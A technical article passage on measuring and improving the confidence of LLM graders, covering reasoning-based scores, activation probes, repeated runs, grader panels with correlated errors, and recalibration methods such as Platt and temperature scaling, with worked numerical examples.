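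In the company's own tests, the method's usefulness varied by rubric. On a rubric that asks whether details such as dates and quantities match the source, sending 22.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts to a person would catch 87.7% of the mistakes. For GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.915 on that rubric, compared with 0.706 for token probabilities. On a rubric about exaggerated promises, where there is little evidence to quote, VERDI scored 0.459, which is below chance, while stated confidence reached 0.735. Some other figures are based on very few errors. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC of 0.977 for grammar comes from 475 verdicts that were 99.4% accurate, so only about three were wrong.

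VERDI can't detect an analysis that is consistent but wrong. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8, often because the grader had misread the evidence and then reasoned correctly from the mistake. The fitted weights also depend on the task. Weights fitted to the company's data had an AUROC of only 0.517 on SummEval, though weights fitted to FEVER reached 0.761 on the company's data.

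### Probes on activations

A probe can use information that the model never writes down. Radharapu and colleagues tested theirs on graders that reason before choosing the better of two answers. From the activations h in a layer near the middle of the model, the probe calculates:

Confidence = w · h + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise the Brier score, and leaves the grader itself unchanged. The Brier score is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true probability, so it rewards calibration directly. The team used 4,000 labelled judgements, half about correct answers and half about human preferences. They also prompted the graders to express any uncertainty in their reasoning, so that the activations could reflect it.

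The alternatives were the grader's stated confidence and the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority. The table shows the average ECE of six graders built on Llama and Qwen models. Three are from the J1 family, whose models were trained to reason before grading.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, same source as the training data | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
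| Human preferences, same source | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench, new and difficult | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench, new and easier | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probe was best on the first three sets and worst on RewardBench, where it was underconfident. Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is desirable where overconfidence is harmful, as in medical or legal advice. They also point out that stated confidence looks well calibrated on RewardBench only because the graders are usually right on that set.

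For J1-Llama-8B, both the stated confidence and the probe's estimate seem to have been almost the same on an easy benchmark as on a difficult one. The grader was right on 84.4% of RewardBench and 54.9% of JudgeBench. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench, so it averaged about 0.84 on the first and, if the grader was overconfident throughout, 0.81 on the second. By the same calculation, the probe's estimate averaged about 0.65 on RewardBench and 0.68 on JudgeBench, if its errors all went in one direction on each set. The probe's averages were closer to the grader's accuracy on JudgeBench than on RewardBench.

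The probe's correctness AUROC also suggests that much of its advantage lies in the level of its scores. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues report these values:

| Grader | Token probability | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

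The probe separates right verdicts from wrong ones only slightly better than stated confidence does, and for GPT-OSS-20B it does worse. A school that wants to send doubtful marks to a teacher would therefore gain little from it. The probe is more useful to someone who needs confidence scores that match actual accuracy.

Girrbach and colleagues train probes to predict whether an answer is good, so the output is a score for the answer instead of confidence in a verdict. The probes read the activations before the model writes anything, so the score can't benefit from reasoning. They chose the better answer in 80% of pairs for Phi-4 and 78% for Qwen3 14B, compared with 74% for each model's written ratings. They were most useful for Prometheus, a small model specialised in grading that couldn't follow the one-token prompts. Its accuracy rose from 66% with written ratings to 73% with a probe.

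These averages are safer to use than the results for individual benchmarks, which may be in the wrong columns. The same models seem to reach 80% to 83% on JudgeBench with a 5-point scale but only 59% to 63% with a 10-point scale, and the probes' results resemble those for the 5-point scale.

Such a probe needs only examples of good and bad answers. Girrbach and colleagues took some from existing preference data and made others without human labels, by treating strong models' answers as good and weak models' answers as bad. The examples made without human labels worked about as well for comparing pairs of answers. For ranking 22 answers, they worked less well for two of the three models. Qwen3 14B's rank correlation, for example, was 0.37 instead of 0.46. One reason may be that the preference data came from the same source as the test. The probe may also have learned to recognise the style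 of strong models, which doesn't help to rank several answers written in that style.

### Access, cost and labels

| Source of the score | Access needed | Extra cost | Labelled examples | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability before reasoning | Output probabilities, with reasoning turned off | None, and cheaper than a full reply | None for ranking | The model wasn't about to give a verdict, or needed to reason |
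| Token probability after reasoning | In practice, an open-weight model | Almost none | None for ranking | One trace has already settled the score |
| Written analysis | The text of the reply | A longer reply and a small program | About 360 to 1,700 per task in VERDI | The analysis is consistent but wrong |
| Activations | The model's internal values | One small calculation per item | 4,000 judgements for Radharapu and colleagues' probe | The new task is easier or harder than the training data |

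Of these sources, a closed reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra provides only the written analysis. Users can also ask the model to state its confidence, which requires no labelled examples. They can then check on a few hundred labelled items whether a VERDI-style score, or even a count of hedges and negations, improves on the stated confidence. However, a grader that is 95% accurate makes only about 20 mistakes on 400 items, which leaves few errors to compare them on.

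A user with an open model can collect all the signals in one run and compare them on the same labelled items. A user without labels can start with token probabilities if the permitted tokens hold nearly all the probability. Probes need more upkeep because new training can change what the activations represent. Radharapu and colleagues warn that a team may have to refit the probe whenever it retrains the grader.

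## What do repeated runs and panels of graders add?

When a reasoning grader's uncertainty shows up as different verdicts across traces, a user can recover some of it by running the grader several times on the same item and counting the verdicts. Suppose a grader flags a bad answer in 90% of runs and a good answer in 60%. A single run on each answer ranks them correctly 36% of the time, ranks them incorrectly 6% of the time, and ties them the other 58%. With half credit for ties, that is a score of 0.65. Comparing the share of runs that flag each answer, with ten runs per answer, raises the score to about 0.95.

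Taking a majority vote loses this gain. As the number of runs grows, the vote flags both answers more reliably, so they end up with the same result. Anyone who needs graded scores should keep the share of runs that flagged each answer.

### How finely a vote share can rank

With n runs, a vote share can take n + 1 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n. If the grader would flag the item in a fraction p of all possible runs, the standard error of the vote share is:

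√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.7 and n = 10, the standard error is about 0.14, so ten runs can't reliably distinguish an item at 0.7 from one at 0.8. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The coarse steps matter most for alarms with a strict limit on false positives. With ten runs, the strictest threshold is ten flags out of ten. If all ten runs flag the same 3% of safe texts, no threshold brings the false positive rate below 3%. Ten runs also can't separate a text that the grader would flag 99% of the time from one it would flag 99.9% of the time, because the first gets ten flags in about 90% of cases and the second in about 99%.

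Repetition does help with false alarms caused by an unlucky trace. If the grader flags a safe text with near certainty in 20% of runs, a single run has a 20% chance of putting it at the top of the ranking, but ten runs will almost never all flag it. How much this improves recall at a strict limit is an open question, because Dadkhahi and colleagues measured average error and accuracy, and Del and colleagues measured correctness AUROC.

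### Mistakes that every run repeats

Repeated runs measure how consistent a grader is. If it misreads a document the same way every time, the wrong grade has a vote share of 1 and looks certain.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the grader's own majority, but this varied widely between questions. One grader was unanimous on eight questions and the other on ten, while each had more than 20% of its runs in the minority on eight questions. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result with 95% probability, though the 50-run result may itself be wrong. Disagreement may be lower on ordinary items shown in a fixed order, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order.

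More verdicts can't correct a grader that consistently favors the wrong system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared graders with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with people on which system was better in 22 pairs after 25 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach the human result on 8 pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16.

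A cheap test shows in advance how much voting can improve accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that two runs on each labelled item are enough to set bounds on the gain from any number of runs, for decisions with two options. Suppose a grader is right in 80% of runs:

- If both runs are right on 80% of the items, the grader is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, so voting gains nothing.
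- If both runs are right on only 64% of the items, the grader has an 80% chance of being right on every item. A majority of three runs would then be right 89.6% of the time, and more runs would bring accuracy close to 100%.

Real graders fall between these extremes.

### A fitted model for votes and ties

Counting votes is harder when the grader can also declare a tie, as in the study Dadkhahi and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. They showed text A first in half of the runs and text B first in the other half. A majority vote treats a 5 to 4 result the same as a 9 to 0 result, so they fitted a model that uses all the counts.

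For a votes for A, b votes for B and c ties in n runs, the method calculates how far one side leads and how common ties are:

s = ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1))

t = log((c + 1)/(n + 1))

It then uses a model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970 for comparisons with ties. With u = βs and η = η₀ + γt, the probabilities are:

P(A) = eᵘ/Z, P(B) = e⁻ᵘ/Z, P(tie) = e^η/Z, where Z = eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + e^η

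The three constants are fitted to labelled examples. β sets how much a lead counts, η₀ sets how common ties are in general, and γ sets how much the grader's own tie votes count. The fitting procedure minimises a version of the Brier score for ordered outcomes, which penalises a prediction of A more heavily when the truth is B than when it is a tie.

With β = 1.2, η₀ = 1.8 and γ = 0.5, which are typical of the values fitted for one of the tasks, two sets of twelve votes give:

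| Votes for A, B and tie | P(A) | P(B) | P(tie) | Majority vote | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.53 | A | Tie |
| 11, 0, 1 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.34 | A | A |

The method uses the probabilities to pick the verdict with the lowest expected error, where confusing a tie with a preference counts as 1 and choosing the wrong side counts as 2. It therefore chooses A or B only if that option's probability is above one half, and otherwise declares a tie.

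The team tested the method on translations and on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. They used 5% of each dataset for fitting, typically 50 to 100 items, and found little improvement beyond 60 to 80 items. The table shows the average error with 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "always tie" column follows from the share of pairs labelled as ties.

| Dataset | Always "tie" | Majority vote | Fitted model |
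|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.451 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise instruction following | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.414 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 0.502 | 0.384 | 0.285 |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 0.502 | 0.402 | 0.285 |
| Translation, Chinese to English | 0.817 | 0.527 | 0.497 |
| Translation, English to German | 0.763 | 0.648 | 0.588 |

The fitted model had the lowest error on every dataset. On Factuality, the error of majority voting rose from 0.615 with four runs to 0.647 with twelve, because the extra votes reinforced preferences that the labels didn't support. The grader's majority was a tie on about 6% of these pairs, compared with 53% in the labels.

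The large gain on Factuality comes mostly from learning to answer "tie", since always giving that answer would have produced nearly the same error. When one answer was better, the majority vote picked it 81% of the time and the fitted model only 34%. The ties also come partly from how the team built the test, which labels any two rejected answers as equal even if one is much worse.

The results on the other datasets are more convincing. In Chinese-to-English translation, the majority vote produced too many ties (49%, against 18% in the labels). The fitted model produced fewer, and it picked the better translation in 60% of the pairs that had one, compared with 49% for the majority vote. With 12 runs, it also agreed with the consensus of the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did.

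Majority voting used no labelled examples, so the comparison favours the fitted model. A fairer baseline would have been a simple rule that declares a tie unless one side leads by a margin chosen using those examples.

A fitted model works only for the prompt and task it was fitted on. The team tested graders with three versions of a prompt on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%, depending on the prompt. Constants fitted on translation usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa.

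### Combining two runs with stated confidence

Vote shares improve a great deal when a user combines them with the model's stated confidence. Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions and calculated:

Combined score = ½ × vote share + ½ × mean stated confidence

Both terms refer to the most common answer, so the mean covers only the runs that gave that answer. The table shows the average correctness AUROC.

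| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Vote share, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs | Combined, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining vote share with stated confidence over two runs beat using either signal alone over eight. With two runs, the vote share can only be 1 if the answers match or 0.5 if they don't, so it ranks items poorly by itself. Stated confidence can order the items within each of these two groups. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted. The two signals became more alike as the number of runs grew, which helps explain why most of the gain came from the second run.

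The 12.9-point gain in mathematics depends heavily on a set of only 60 competition problems, where AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895. The two larger sets gained about 8 points on average, closer to the 6.4-point gain in the other subjects.

Comparing repeated runs may reveal less about a grader's uncertainty than about that of a model answering open questions. Wrong answers to an open question can differ from run to run, which shows that the model is uncertain. A grader choosing between two verdicts can be wrong in only one way, so its mistakes match more often. Two matching runs are also weak evidence that a grader is certain. If it gives one verdict 70% of the time and the other 30%, two runs will still agree 58% of the time.

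### Pooling distributions before taking a score

Several different graders can correct mistakes that one grader would repeat. Their scores are usually averaged, but graders with different probability distributions can have the same score. On a scale from 1 to 3, the probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both have a mean of 2, although the first grader is split between the extremes and the second is certain of the middle. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the graders' distributions before taking the mean.

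The order makes no difference if the user simply averages the distributions with fixed weights, because the mean of the average is the average of the means. JudgeMoE multiplies the probabilities instead:

q(k) ∝ [p₁(k)^w₁ × p₂(k)^w₂ × … × pₘ(k)^wₘ]^(1/T)

Here pⱼ(k) is grader j's probability for score k, and the weights w add up to 1. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, uses the graders' distributions to set the weights for each item. The study used a temperature T of 0.7; values below 1 make the result more concentrated.

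Suppose one grader gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, for a mean of 2.5. If a second grader has a mean of 2, the average of the two means is 2.25, however certain the second grader is. Multiplying the graders' probabilities instead, with equal weights and T = 1, pulls the combined score closer to 2 when the second grader is more certain. The combined score is 2.34 if the second grader's probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and 2.13 if they are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05.

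The team tested six small graders with 7 to 12 billion parameters on ten combinations of dataset and scale. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383 for JudgeMoE, 0.304 for multiplying with equal weights, and 0.341 for the best single grader in each combination. JudgeMoE's advantage over the best single grader could be due to chance on these ten combinations, but with six more added, it averaged 0.039 and was statistically significant.

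Full distributions account for only a small part of the gain. A version that received only each grader's most likely score and mean score reached 0.367. The method can fail when one grader is poor, because a probability near zero pulls down the product. On one translation test, JudgeMoE had a correlation of 0.038, while its best member reached 0.141 alone. Removing the weak graders and retraining raised JudgeMoE's correlation to 0.165.

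These graders gave a score without reasoning first. After a grader reasons, a single run puts nearly all the probability on one score, so pooling single runs would amount to combining votes. A user could instead run each reasoning grader repeatedly, count how often it gives each score, and pool the resulting distributions. Adding a small amount to every count would keep a score that no run gave from getting a probability of zero.

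### Why shared errors limit a panel

Averaging cancels errors only if the graders make different ones. If every grader's error has variance σ² and any two graders' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of m graders has an error variance of:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Adding graders shrinks only the second term. The panel is therefore worth as much as this number of independent graders:

Effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

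If n graders' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is worth as much as averaging the scores of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. The errors of JudgeMoE's six graders had an average correlation of 0.78, which makes them worth about 1.2 independent graders. The formula also applies to repeated runs of one grader, where ρ is the share of its error variance that recurs in every run.

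*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Five graders provided 90% of that.

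All nine graders gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the graders had made their mistakes independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one grader disagreed. A panel's vote share can therefore help rank items by how doubtful they are, but a unanimous vote does not prove that a label is correct.

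Using models from different companies didn't make the graders independent. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

The panel's majority vote was also no better than its best member in most tests. It was 0.2 points ahead on the main dataset, 6.5 points behind on a similar one, and 2.8 points behind on RewardBench. But a user needs labels to know which grader is best, and the majority vote matched the best one without them on the main dataset, where individual graders ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. Many items were ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable minority readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were equivalent to only 2.7 independent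 ones.

Different kinds of grader share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing out reasoning. Three language models judged 84 items on which the decision model had been confidently wrong, and they repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible reason is that the rubric's wording clearly points to an answer that differs from the label, in which case the label may be wrong.

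### What the extra runs cost

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares cost and accuracy on RewardBench 2, where a grader scores four answers from 1 to 10 and is correct if the best one gets the highest score. Averaging eight runs of GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and the first three runs gave most of the gain. Ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%.

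Much of that gain may come from having fewer ties, which counted as wrong. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, choosing at random would have brought the single run to about 82% and the average of eight to about 84%. The spread of a smaller model's scores across runs was a weak sign of mistakes (AUROC 0.60).

| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight runs of GPT-5.4, averaged | 5 times one run | 81.5% accuracy, up from 71.7% |
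| Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, with a one-sentence criterion for each kind of task | About 1.3 times one GPT-5.4 run | 81.5% accuracy |
| JudgeMoE with six small graders | 1.4 times one run of DeepSeek-V3.2, by estimated computation | Lower correlation than DeepSeek-V3.2 in three of four tests |

Lail and Markham's eight runs cost only five times as much as one because they requested all eight replies together and paid for the prompt once. They also turned reasoning off. A reasoning grader writes a new trace for every run, so when the trace is much longer than the prompt, eight runs cost nearly eight times as much. For such a grader, a second run combined with stated confidence is a sensible place to start. Comparing the two runs on a few hundred labelled items then shows whether the grader's mistakes vary enough for further runs to help.

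## What can recalibration on labelled examples repair?

Once a user has labelled examples, recalibration costs almost nothing, unlike repeated runs, which cost money on every new item. The user fits a mapping from the grader's raw scores to probabilities using the labels, then applies it to each new score. This can correct scores that are too extreme, but it can't separate two items that have the same score.

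Suppose a grader marks 200 answers as right (1) or wrong (0), and people then check them all:

| Grader's score | Answers | Actually right | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 80 | 12 | 0.15 |

Recalibration gives each of the two groups a score equal to its share of right answers. This lowers ECE from 0.21 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.16. Class AUROC stays at 0.79 because the two groups contain the same answers and keep the same order.

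Suppose a company publishes an answer without review only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. With the raw scores, the company publishes 120 answers, 30 of them wrong. With the recalibrated scores, it correctly publishes nothing without review, since neither group meets the standard. But 90 of the 120 answers are right, and the score can't show which ones.

### Four ways to fit the mapping

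Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on log-odds. Let L = log(p/(1 − p)) for a raw score p, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns log-odds back into a probability. The new score q is then:

- Temperature scaling: q = σ(L/T)
- Platt scaling: q = σ(aL + b)

The user chooses the constants that minimise the logarithmic loss on the labelled items. A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, so with T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed temperature scaling for classifiers and found that it beat more flexible methods on images. Platt scaling adds a second constant, b, which shifts all the scores up or down. This helps if the grader is too lenient or too strict.

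Histogram binning sorts the labelled items into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. Isotonic regression finds the bins from the data by minimising Σ(y − q)², where y is the label and q is the recalibrated score, under the condition that q never falls as the raw score rises. For example, if five answers in order of rising score have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

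| Method | Constants to fit | Result for the 200 answers | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.79 and 0.21 | 16 helped on average in the tests below |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.75 and 0.15 | 16 helped on average, with slightly more risk |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | 0.75 and 0.15 | At least 10 per bin, or about 100 for a standard error of 0.05 |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | 0.75 and 0.15 | About 1,000 to match or beat Platt scaling |

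The figure for isotonic regression is a rule of thumb from the *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The minimum of 10 per bin comes from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026).

Temperature scaling gives a different result for the 200 answers because its single constant moves both scores equally far from their ends of the scale. At best, it gives both verdicts a confidence of 79%, the grader's overall accuracy. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 also have infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap them before scaling, for example at 0.000001 and 0.999999.

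This limitation can be serious. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all four methods to the stated confidence of small models that answered questions, using half of the labels, and measured ECE on the other half:

| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
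| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5. If a model is right only 20% of the time and always gives a confidence above 0.5, temperature scaling can lower its confidence no further than 0.5, which leaves an ECE of at least 0.30. This limit probably explains the first three rows.

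In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Methods that fit a smooth curve generally did better than methods that group scores into bins. For yes-or-no labels, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives, all based on log-odds or logarithms of the probabilities. When the team applied Platt scaling to the probabilities themselves, as scikit-learn does for some classifiers, it made the predictions of older tabular models worse. Using log-odds probably matters even more for graders with extreme scores, because scores such as 0.99 and 0.9999 are far apart in log-odds but almost the same as probabilities. The benchmark included no language models, so its ranking may not carry over to graders.

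### What no mapping can repair

A strictly increasing mapping can't change AUROC, because it preserves the result of every comparison between a positive and a negative item, including ties. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for graders in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope, a, is positive.

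Other mappings can reorder groups of items if the raw scores ranked them wrongly. But no function of the score alone can separate items with the same score. Berta and colleagues make this point using the Brier score decomposition, in which no mapping can increase resolution and one that merges different scores can reduce it. Isotonic regression merges scores that fall on the same step. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, it lowered average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.589.

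Recalibration can repair extreme scores as long as they differ. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* studied a decision model whose median confidence was 0.999 in one group of decisions. The fitted Platt constants were a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, which turn 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into 0.67, 0.78 and 0.86. Temperature scaling spread the middle 80% of the items between 0.41 and 0.93. If scores all look like 1, it is therefore worth counting the distinct values at full precision before giving up on them.

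Recalibration can also push scores closer together. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling and a related method often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03. But they gave most items nearly the same score, close to the base rate, and Brier scores stayed high. The raw scores may have contained little information, in which case a calibrated score has to stay near the base rate. That explanation is more likely than the paper's, which counts the result against the methods.

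In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), recalibration narrowed the range of scores for a different reason. The three graders were stricter than a panel of medical experts, so isotonic regression, fitted to about 300 of the panel's scores, raised the graders' scores. Because the scale ended at 5, this bunched them closer together near the top.

### Adding a second signal

Items with the same score can be separated with information from another source. Suppose a second grader, from a different company, also judges the 200 answers:

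| First grader | Second grader | Answers | Actually right | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 63 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |

AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.87, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.14. The company can now publish the 70 answers that both graders accept, of which 7 are wrong.

For signals with many values, Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, extends Platt scaling with a term for the extra signal x:

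q = σ(aL + cx + b)

Li also proves that adding another grader's verdict can't worsen the best achievable Brier score, and improves it only if the verdict carries information about the label that the first signals lack. The proof assumes that the user knows the true probabilities. With a limited number of labels, each extra constant adds error, so adding a weak signal can make the score worse.

The formula also assumes that x shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every score. This is reasonable when x is a second verdict, but not when x is a count of hedges in the trace, because a hedge should lower the probability for an answer scored 1 and raise it for an answer scored 0. For hedge counts, the formula needs a term for the product of x and L.

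The second signal can also be a feature that biases the grader. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and graders respond to the same underlying quality, but that features such as length also influence the grader. If the grader's score is β × quality + γ × length, then:

Quality = (grader's score − γ × length)/β

One recalibration method gives different corrected scores to two answers with the same raw score but different lengths. For ratings with several levels, it fits cut points that divide the quality scale into ratings. With a few human labels, it brought six graders closer to human ratings on two benchmarks. For graders that reason before scoring, the researchers estimated the probability of each rating from several runs instead of one.

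### How a good fit goes wrong

A mapping looks better than it is on the labels used to fit it. The ECE of 0 for the 200 answers is automatic, because each new score is the share of correct answers among those same answers. Isotonic regression can mislead even more, because if the three labelled answers with the lowest scores happen to be wrong, it gives them a probability of exactly 0. The user should therefore test the mapping on separate labels or use cross-validation. Items used to write the grader's prompt are also unsuitable for fitting, since the grader probably does better on them than on new ones.

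A mapping can also fail on a new task. Afrin and Shihab tested eight small open graders on eight kinds of task, such as maths problems, summaries and code. Each grader stated the probability that an answer was right. The researchers fitted mappings on one task and applied them to another, then compared them with mappings fitted on just 16 labels from the new task:

| Mapping | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases where it did harm |
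|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The paper's summary compares the first and last rows, which differ in both method and labels. New labels made a large difference for Platt scaling but only a small one for temperature scaling, where the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Each test used only 24 items, so only the averages are very informative.

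The raw Brier score averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a 0.5. The best mapping lowered it to about 0.243, only slightly below 0.25. This mapping removed the error caused by overconfidence, but the graders' scores ranked answers too poorly for recalibration to lower the Brier score much further.

Applying a mapping fitted on a different task was riskier for better graders, whose raw scores needed less correction. Platt scaling fitted on another task made scores worse in 55% of cases with four graders of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 on average, while recalibrating with 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount.

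A change in the base rate alone is easier to handle if the user knows the new rate. About 51% of the 200 answers were right. Suppose only 20% are right in a new batch, and the grader's true and false positive rates stay the same. The user multiplies the odds behind each score by the new base odds and divides by the old ones:

- 0.75 has odds of 3, which become 3 × 0.25/1.04 = 0.72, or a probability of 0.42.
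- 0.15 becomes 0.04 in the same way.

Estimating the new rate from unlabelled scores made the Brier score worse on average in Afrin and Shihab's tests. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibrated scores without labels from the new task or further assumptions.

Recalibration changes the scores, so any threshold applied to them has to change too. When Afrin and Shihab kept a threshold of 0.5 after applying Platt scaling fitted on other tasks, the share of answers that passed fell from 74% to 37%.

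The calibration also needs to be refitted when the model version or prompt changes, because the same score may then mean something different. Even changing the hosting service can matter, as Xu's results for gpt-oss-120b showed. Refitting requires no new human labels if the user has kept the old labelled items and runs the changed grader on them.

Finally, the labels themselves may be wrong. If people mislabel a share e of the answers at random, in both directions, then:

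Observed share = (1 − e) × true share + e × (1 − true share)

With a label error rate of e = 0.1, an observed share of 0.75 corresponds to a true share of 0.81, so the company in the example could publish all 120 answers after all. However good the grader is, the observed share can exceed 0.9 only by chance. Sampling error is just as important here, because with 120 answers the 95% interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.67 to 0.83, which includes the company's threshold.

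### Correcting an overall pass rate

A user who only wants to know what share of answers is right doesn't need a calibrated score for each one. The grader's verdicts are enough if the user also knows its sensitivity (true positive rate) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025 and presented at ICML 2026, uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

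Share right = (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 200-answer example, sensitivity is 90/102 = 0.882 and specificity is 68/98 = 0.694. Suppose the grader passes 42% of 10,000 new answers. Correcting for its error rates gives an estimated share of correct answers of (0.42 + 0.694 − 1)/(0.882 + 0.694 − 1) = 0.20. The average of the recalibrated scores would be 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.15 = 0.40, twice as high, because those scores are still based on the old base rate of 51%.

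The paper also gives a formula for the uncertainty. With n new answers, and with m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the labelled set, the variance is approximately:

[pass rate × (1 − pass rate)/n + (1 − share right)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + (share right)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

For the example, this gives a 95% interval of about 20% ± 13 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 98 wrong answers, so extra labels should go to wrong answers first. According to the paper, about 200 labels can bring the interval's width below 10 points, but the estimated share in that case is exactly zero, and the interval is narrower because it is cut off at zero.

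In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals included the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

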